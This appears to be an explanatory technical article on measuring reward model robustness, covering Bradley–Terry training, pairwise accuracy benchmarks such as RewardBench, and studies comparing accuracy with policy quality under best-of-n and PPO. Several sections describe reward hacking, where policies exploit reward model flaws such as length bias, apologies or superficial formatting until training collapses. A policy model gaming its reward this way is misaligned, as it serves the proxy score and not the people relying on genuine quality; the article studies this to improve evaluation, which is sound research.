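# Measuring reward model robustness beyond static preference accuracy

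## What a reward model is and what its accuracy score measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score for how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use these scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses, or to choose among its outputs. The practice spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, called the policy, learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

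Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs, which is how often the better response in a pair gets the higher score. Robustness, by contrast, is how reliably the scores still reflect response quality after training or selection has pushed the policy towards high-scoring responses, which may not resemble the test pairs.

### From preference pairs to scores

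The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. The prompt asks for the name of the South African president. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and this answer is the preferred one.

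The labels do not have to come from people hired to compare answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. Human annotators labelled the first, and upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange determined the labels in the second. In the third, the worse answers came from a language model instructed to write them. Automation also makes larger datasets possible. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs. People verified a small part under a strict protocol, and language models and earlier reward models labelled or filtered the rest. The team trained on the 26 million pairs that remained.

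To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. They then fit it to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one, the model sets the probability of that preference to

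$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, the average negative logarithm of this probability over the $m$ pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 2 points above the other, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and add 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points below the other, the pair adds 2.13, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

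The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. Two reward models therefore need a common scale before their scores can be plotted on one chart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, but in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values.

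Reward models come in several types. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning that leads to an answer (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, such as a rating for one response or the label of the best among several.

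### How the score becomes a target

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring response becomes the output. The policy's weights do not change.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm of the early large RLHF systems, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones somewhat more probable while limiting the size of each update. The cycle then repeats with responses from the changed policy. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that training maximizes

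$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting policy's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the optimized policy writes. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. The constant $\tau$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

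KL divergence is also used to measure optimization pressure, meaning how strongly selection or training favours high scores. For best-of-$n$, Gao and colleagues calculate it without an experiment, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing among 16 responses gives about 1.8 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), among 1,000 gives 5.9, and among 60,000 gives 10. The growth is slow because best-of-$n$ only searches among responses the starting policy would have written. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for a comparable gain, and some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although it works well within one method.

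### Pairwise accuracy and the leaderboard

Pairwise accuracy is the share of fixed response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big].$$

Take an invented test set of four pairs.

| Prompt | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Difference | Correct? |
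|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a capital city | 1.8 | 0.3 | +1.5 | Yes |
| Summarize an article | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Fix a bug | 2.4 | −0.6 | +3.0 | Yes |
| Explain a tax rule | 0.2 | 2.2 | −2.0 | No |

The reward model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Accuracy gives the near-tie on the summary the same weight as the clear win on the bug, and is unaffected by the size of the mistake on the tax rule. The Bradley–Terry loss on the same four pairs is 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 of a reward model that gives every response the same score. If the last difference were −0.1 instead of −2.0, the loss would drop to 0.41, but accuracy would still be 75%.

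How to interpret an accuracy score depends on the pairs in the test set. Random guessing scores 50%. On the older test sets that came out of RLHF projects, accuracy tops out somewhere between 60 and 70% because people disagree about which response is better. For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) sought pairs with a verifiable reason for the label, such as working code against the same code with a bug, or a refusal against a harmful answer. They assembled 2,985 prompts in four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), added the older test sets at half weight, and evaluated more than 80 models. The best open model at publication scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on hard chat, which includes rejected responses that look polished but answer a slightly different question.

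RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models, and its public leaderboard gave developers a single score to raise. By mid-2025 several open models scored 93 to 95, and Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork models, found that 16 of the top 20 derived from the same base model or used highly similar training data. They also compared 31 open reward models on seven newer benchmarks and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. For most of its prompts, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Like the original, it mainly tests accuracy on responses chosen beforehand.

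### Proxy, gold signal and Goodhart's law

People who train a policy want good responses, and they use a reward model as a proxy for response quality. The gold signal is whatever an experiment treats as true quality, which may be the votes of human or model judges, a checked answer to a mathematics problem, or the score from a second reward model. Gao and colleagues chose a second reward model because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed. They used one large reward model in place of humans to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and could then get the "true" score of any response from the large model. The limitation is that the large model also misjudges some responses.

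Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reward modelling, this is called overoptimization. As a policy is optimized harder against the proxy reward, that reward keeps rising while the gold signal stalls or falls. The related term reward hacking emphasises the policy's behaviour, and means that the policy learns undesirable behaviours because a flawed reward model scores them highly.

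Response length is the best-studied example. Annotators tend to choose longer answers, partly for good reason, because a longer answer may contain more information. In the reward model training data that *RRM* (2024) examines, the chosen response is the longer one in around 60% of pairs. A reward model that scored responses only by length would therefore be more accurate than chance on such data.

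Singhal and colleagues studied this on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Their reward model was 61.5% accurate, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Training with PPO against this model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained within bins; the rest came from the shift to longer answers. When they retrained the reward model on pairs balanced by length, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

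The experiment does not show that quality fell. Simulated judges, language models that stand in for human raters, still preferred the PPO answers to the starting policy's 58% of the time. But those judges may favour length themselves, since a policy that Singhal and colleagues trained with no reward except closeness to a target length won 56% of the time. The experiment does show that the optimizer found the feature that raised the reward most, and that this feature could not have been predicted from the 61.5% accuracy.

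Developers have known about the length problem for years and have curated their data against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a correct answer stays correct when padded. They lengthened correct solutions from about 170 words to about 480 and checked how often these still outscored a wrong answer of ordinary length. All five models showed a length effect. Padding helped correct solutions in an older model but hurt them in several newer ones, where a concise wrong answer could outscore a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when curating their data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists further features that other researchers have found to affect scores, including overconfidence, agreement with the user's opinion, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace.

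### Dataset error, exploitability and policy outcome

Discussions of reward model quality often conflate three quantities. The first is error on a fixed dataset, which accuracy measures and which depends only on the reward model and the pairs in the dataset. The second is exploitability, the amount of gold reward lost when a policy or an attacker searches for high proxy reward. It also depends on who searches, by what method and how hard. The third is the policy outcome, the measured quality of the policy after optimization against the reward model.

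A reward model can have high accuracy on random pairs and still usually choose a bad response from a large sample. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 5% of a policy's responses are padded non-answers, worse than anything else it writes, and that the reward model scores them above everything else but ranks all other responses perfectly. On random pairs of the policy's responses, the reward model errs only when a padded response is paired with an ordinary one. This happens in about 10% of pairs, so its accuracy is about 90%. If the same reward model chooses the best of 64 responses, it picks a padded one whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%.

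A reward model's exploitability does not by itself determine the quality of a policy trained on it. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every response, a search will find little to exploit, but a policy will learn almost nothing from it. A highly exploitable reward model can still produce a decent policy if training stops early. The result also depends on factors outside the reward model, including the starting policy, the training prompts and the optimizer settings.

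In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward model error from policy regret, the quality lost by optimizing a policy for the proxy instead of the gold signal. In their view, the purpose of measuring reward model error is to predict regret, but accuracy predicted regret only loosely in their experiments. Malik and colleagues likewise regard a high accuracy score as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

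Training a policy against every candidate reward model and comparing the results takes a lot of compute with PPO, because each run needs fresh responses from the changing policy at every stage. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling but ran PPO with only 17, though the need for reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy also limited their choice. A full run is also hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from a bad final policy whether the reward model or the optimization was at fault. A useful robustness measure therefore has to predict exploitability and the policy outcome for reward models that nobody has yet trained a policy against, using much less compute than the training run.

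## How well accuracy has predicted policy quality in experiments

To test whether accuracy predicts policy quality, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, optimize the same starting policy against each, and compare the ranking of the reward models by accuracy with the ranking of the resulting policies by quality. Results have varied with the optimization method and with how much the reward models differ in quality.

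### Ninety pairs of proxy and gold

Wen and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a reward model as the gold signal, but they wanted many proxy–gold pairs. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mixture of public preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They arranged the flips so that, for example, two copies of the data with 5% and 15% of labels flipped would disagree on 10% of their labels. Each model then served in turn as the gold signal, with the other nine as its proxies, which gives 90 pairs.

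Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench response pairs that the proxy and gold models rank the same way. To get the policy outcomes, the team optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each of the ten proxies on the 2,733 distinct RewardBench prompts, once with best-of-1,280 sampling and once with PPO and no KL penalty. The best-of-1,280 sampling alone required about 35 million scored responses.

The ten gold models score on different scales, so raw gains in gold reward are not comparable. Wen and colleagues therefore defined the normalised drop ratio (NDR), which divides the gold gain from optimizing the proxy by the gold gain from optimizing the gold model itself with the same settings:

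$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J_{\text{gold}}(\pi)$ is the average gold score of a policy's responses, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ are the policies optimized against the proxy and the gold model. If $\pi_0$ averages 0, $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ averages 2.0, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ averages 1.5, the NDR is 0.75. A value of 1 means that $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ improved as much as $\pi_{\text{gold}}$, 0 means that it did not improve, and a negative value means that it got worse. Higher is better, despite the word "drop" in the name. The NDR is a practical estimate of policy regret, which can't be computed exactly because nobody knows how to find the best policy reachable within a given KL divergence.

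Accuracy and NDR had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. (Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.) Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-$n$ being more local and stable, which makes its results easier to predict.

Developers usually want to know whether the most accurate reward model will produce the best policy. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues noted where the most accurate proxy's policy ranked among the nine, then averaged the reciprocals of these ranks. This average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and about 0.31 if one picked a proxy at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-$n$ and 0.52 for PPO.

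Proxies with similar accuracy often had quite different NDRs. One reason accuracy cannot fully determine the NDR is that accuracy is symmetric. If reward model A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, then B agrees with A on 80% of pairs. But optimizing A and grading with B is a different experiment from optimizing B and grading with A, and the NDRs showed no clear symmetry, with more extreme values under PPO. The shape of the gold reward curve also varied with the choice of gold model. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-$n$ selection became stronger. When it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those tested against the first gold model. A simple model that treats the proxy as the gold score plus normally distributed noise could not explain all of these results.

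Random label flips are an artificial source of error, since real reward models also share systematic biases such as the preference for length. Wen and colleagues tried two other sources, using only best-of-$n$. They trained one group of reward models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same data, and a second group of ten on successively larger portions of the data. The correlation was much lower in the second group, possibly because its members were similar. They also ran best-of-32 with a range of public reward models and had GPT-4o grade the chosen responses on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The grades again tended to rise with RewardBench accuracy, but reward models of similar accuracy again gave different results.

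The PPO correlation also depends on the KL penalty. When Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with different penalties, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05, and was 0.63 at 0.10. Meanwhile, the average reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38, so accuracy became a better predictor of the overall order, but the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy. The main experiment gave a correlation of 0.61 for the same reward models, also without a penalty, and the paper does not explain why this differs from 0.48. The difference suggests that ten reward models are too few to estimate such a correlation to the first decimal place.

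### Which test pairs predict best

Measuring accuracy on responses from the policy to be optimized seems natural. Wen and colleagues tried this by building each test set from the responses of a single language model.

| Source of test responses | Correlation with best-of-$n$ outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench originals (many models) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
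| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted policy quality best for PPO and worst for best-of-$n$. Its lead for PPO was smaller than the variation between repeated samples of the test set.

The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt into bins by gold score, then built test sets by drawing the preferred response from one bin and the rejected response from another. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-$n$ when the test set paired a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO when it paired a top response with a middling one. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so its responses rank higher by gold score and the proxy's errors on top responses do more damage. If so, a test set built from responses of ordinary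 quality misses the errors that matter most for PPO.

How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the category of prompts used to measure it. In the best-of-$n$ experiment, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Matching the category mattered less elsewhere. For ordinary chat, accuracy on hard chat prompts predicted the outcome better (0.68) than accuracy on ordinary chat prompts did (0.53). The pattern did not hold under PPO, where accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with the mathematics outcome, possibly because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one category carries over to the others, whereas best-of-$n$ handles each prompt separately.

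In a further test, GPT-4o reworded some of the test prompts or replaced them with new prompts of the same category, while the prompts used to judge the policy stayed the same. Rewording had little effect on the best-of-$n$ correlation, but the PPO correlation kept falling as the share of reworded prompts grew, even though the rewording was supposed to preserve the meaning.

### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

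The downstream study for RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, used real evaluation tasks in place of a gold reward model. For best-of-16, the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, instruction following, general reasoning and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked its favourites, and the team scored these as the policy's answers. The average result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. (Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

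Two features of the design favour a high correlation. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and the team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. For many prompts, most of a stronger policy's 16 responses were correct, so the reward models had few differences in quality to detect. The correlation therefore holds for a policy whose responses vary a lot in quality.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy against 17 reward models and averaged the scores on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. A version of it trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

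| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

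RewardBench 2 identified the bad reward models, some of which the team had trained on flipped labels. Above about 50, its scores no longer helped predict policy quality. The nine good reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine.

The reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave some of the worst policies. The top scorer, at 72.9, also gave the best result in best-of-16, yet PPO against it produced a policy at 54.5, barely above the starting point and close to the 54.2 reached with a reward model that scored 21.9 on the benchmark. The two lineages, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, share a base model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL penalty. Training the reward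 model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also lowered the result, though by less.

RewardBench 2 gives no correlation for PPO, but it lists the results needed to calculate one. Across the 17 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score has a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the best-of-16 result and −0.04 with the PPO result. The Pearson correlation with the PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 when the single worst reward model is left out. Four other sets of benchmark scores, including those of the original RewardBench, showed the same mismatch, so a flaw specific to RewardBench 2 is probably not the cause.

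These PPO results come from one policy, and only five of the 17 reward models were mismatched. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any overoptimization after a policy's peak and may partly explain why the nine good reward models look so alike. They advise copying the training method of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model and data, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

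### Similar scores, opposite training runs

Benchmarks can also fail to distinguish reward models with very different effects on training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. Qwen3-14B is a general language model used as a judge, and RRM-32B was trained specifically for judging. Their respective accuracies were almost the same on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human preference part of PPE, another reward model benchmark.

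Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, keeping all other settings the same. A third model supplied a reference answer for every training prompt. The policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its response to the reference, and −1 otherwise. A response that exceeded the reference length by more than a set margin (60% for short references, falling to 40% for long ones) also got −1, so padding alone could not earn a positive reward. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation rose with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

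Lai and colleagues propose that the judges' written reasoning explains the collapse. They had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each correct verdict rested on the same grounds as a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge might, for example, prefer the more sympathetic of two replies because it uses bullet points. The verdict is still right on that fixed pair, but a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the reasoning as the cause, and the two judges also differ in size and training.

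Across the seven reward models tested, accuracy had a Pearson correlation with the policy outcome of 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE. The share of pairs with both the right verdict and matching reasoning had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. Most of this gap comes from RRM-32B, the only one of the seven that did serious harm, which its accuracy did not predict. Without RRM-32B, the correlations on HelpSteer3, calculated from the published results, are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure.

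In one of those six, accuracy also failed to predict the better policy, though by a smaller margin. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a judge by rewarding it for correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained against the improved judge averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 of the policy trained against the original.

### A claim of higher correlation

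Some developers of new benchmarks say theirs predict policy quality better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 response pairs built from questions whose askers had stated what they wanted from an answer. In each pair, the preferred response meets those wishes, while the rejected one avoids meeting them but is otherwise good. The team optimized a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, against six reward models with best-of-16 and PPO, and had a larger language model judge the responses by the same personal criteria.

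Accuracy on the new benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 outcome and 0.37 with the PPO outcome, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalized test sets. With only six reward models, however, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings with narrow confidence intervals calculated from the roughly 1,000 pairs in each subject area. Those intervals show that they measured each reward model's accuracy precisely, but not that the relation between accuracy and policy quality would hold for a seventh reward model.

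The individual results also give reason for caution. The main support for the claim is that InternLM2-7B, the most accurate of the six, gave the best policy under both methods. But InternLM2-1.8B, the least accurate, gave the second-best policy under both. It ranked only 54% of pairs correctly on average, and PPO against it raised the policy's score from 0.14 to 0.33. PPO against InternLM2-20B, which ranked 66% of pairs correctly, lowered the score to 0.08.

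Accuracy carries information, but it does not settle which of several good reward models to train on.

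## Why accuracy can miss what optimization exploits

Reward models with the same accuracy can differ in which responses they misjudge, where those responses fall in the ranking, how large the errors are, and how far apart they score responses. Each of these differences can change what a policy learns.

### Responses missing from the test set

A reward model's mistake lowers accuracy only in proportion to how often the affected responses appear in the test set. Optimization makes the policy produce more of the responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates a kind of response that is rare in the test set, the mistake barely lowers accuracy, but the policy may learn to write that kind of response all the time.

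*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until the training run collapsed. Such a flaw might barely affect accuracy on a static test set. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 pairs, only one response contains an apology, and that annotators preferred that response in 15 of them because the user had pointed out a mistake. A reward model that always scores the apology higher gets the other five pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point.

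In the terms of *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a score has a true component and a spurious one. The two may be correlated in the preference data, which makes the score look predictive. If that correlation breaks down once the policy is in use, optimization can move the policy towards responses that score high only on the spurious component. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) conclude in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that "low training error does not guarantee low regret". This leaves open how often low error and high regret occur together in practice.

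One reply is to keep the policy close to where it started. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF. This works for small changes. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any category of response can change by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. At 0.02 nats that is 10 percentage points, so a reward model that judges the starting policy's responses well still judges most of the new ones well. At 2 nats the bound is 100 percentage points, which is no limit, and best-of-16 sampling already reaches 1.8 nats.

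Another option is to measure accuracy on the policy's own responses. Wen and colleagues got mixed results, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on a public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Even this test uses responses from the starting policy, and reinforcement learning goes on to produce others. In best-of-$n$, however, every candidate comes from the starting policy, so the argument that the test misses relevant responses is much weaker. What matters there is which candidates the reward model misjudges.

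### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

Accuracy gives every pair equal weight, but in best-of-$n$ the cost of a mistake depends on whether it changes which response comes first.

Suppose five responses have the gold order A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. One reward model ranks them E, A, B, C, D, so it gets the four pairs containing E wrong and the other six right. A second ranks them A, D, E, B, C and also gets four pairs wrong, because it places D and E above B and C. Both are 60% accurate, but best-of-5 returns the worst response with the first model and the best response with the second.

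The difference grows with the number of candidates. If the gold scores are 5 for A down to 1 for E, and the candidates are a random selection from the five without repeats, the chosen response has these average gold scores:

| Number of candidates | Ranking E A B C D | Ranking A D E B C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

With two candidates, selection is a single pairwise comparison, so reward models with equal accuracy give nearly equal results. The results differ slightly because some misjudged pairs have a larger gap in gold score than others.

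Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also puts most weight on high scores. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\tau$ is the penalty's weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one response scores 3 points above another, its multiplier is about 20 times as large when $\tau = 1$ and about 400 times as large when $\tau = 0.5$. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives how the policy's quality depends on KL divergence when the proxy distorts the gold score, and concludes that distortions among the responses with the highest gold scores do by far the most damage. With these distortions, the policy looks acceptable at small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

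This does not appear to be the main weakness of accuracy. If it were, metrics that give more weight to the top of the ranking should predict policy quality better, but they did not in Wen and colleagues' experiments. With five responses per prompt, normalized discounted cumulative gain, a top-weighted measure from search-engine research, had Spearman correlations of 0.66 with both the best-of-$n$ and the PPO outcome, while ordinary accuracy over all ten pairs had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67. For best-of-$n$, the most informative test pairs matched middling responses with poor ones, which also goes against the argument.

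One possible explanation is that a test with five responses rarely includes any ranked as high as those best-of-1,280 selects. The best of five is usually in the top third of what a policy writes, whereas best-of-1,280 selects from roughly the top thousandth. Another is that the proxies in that experiment differed because of random label flips, which may spread mistakes evenly over the ranking. If so, accuracy measures mistakes at the top as well as it measures any others.

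### Selecting overestimated responses

A reward model whose errors average zero still overestimates the responses it selects. The highest-scoring response usually ranks first partly because it is very good and partly because the reward model overrates it.

Wen and colleagues analyse this with a model in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

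Here $r^*$ is the gold score, $z$ is the reward model's error, and the starting policy averages zero on both scores. For normal variables, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = d\,c, \qquad d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The number $d$ is the share of the proxy gain that is matched by a gain in the gold score. If optimization raises the average proxy score by 1 point, the average gold score rises by $d$ points, and the remaining $1 - d$ points are overestimation.

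Accuracy depends on the same number. For two random responses, the difference in gold score and the difference in proxy score are both normal with mean zero, and their correlation is $\sqrt{d}$. The reward model ranks the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign. For normal variables with correlation $\rho$, this happens with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}, \qquad d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12)\big).$$

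Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, and this closed form gives the same curve. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the proxy gain is real. This share rises to 50% at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

If accuracy is 75% and gold scores and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the response selected by best-of-16 has an average proxy score of 2.5 and an average gold score of 1.25. With best-of-1,000, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the overestimate and the real gain both nearly double. Selecting by gold score would gain $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as much at any $n$, so the normalised drop ratio is always $\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.71 here.

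If errors are normal and independent of quality, gold reward never falls as selection becomes stronger, even when the selected responses are overestimated. A more accurate reward model also always gives a better result, so accuracy would be all that anyone needed to measure. The case against accuracy therefore depends on real errors violating these assumptions, and there is evidence that they do. When Wen and colleagues estimated $d$ from their best-of-$n$ results and plotted it against accuracy, some pairs of proxy and gold models lay well off the predicted curve. In some of their experiments, gold reward declined as selection became stronger, which could not happen if the assumptions held.

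### Heavy-tailed errors

The assumption that very large errors are extremely rare can fail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the errors are heavy-tailed but the gold scores are light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the starting policy. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

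A policy can raise its average score by writing one hugely overrated response slightly more often. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain response once in a million times and the reward model scores it 10,000 points too high. Raising its probability to one in a thousand lifts the average proxy score by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because the policy otherwise behaves as before, and average quality hardly changes. If the error distribution is heavy-tailed, there are always larger errors that give the same gain with even less KL divergence. With a light tail, larger errors are too improbable for this to work. If an error of size $t$ has probability $e^{-t}$, the same 10-point gain requires about 10 nats however large $t$ is.

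A similar result holds when only responses above a threshold proxy score are kept and the errors are independent of quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold scores, the average gold score of the kept responses approaches its value before selection as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and gold scores have no upper bound, the average gold score rises without limit.

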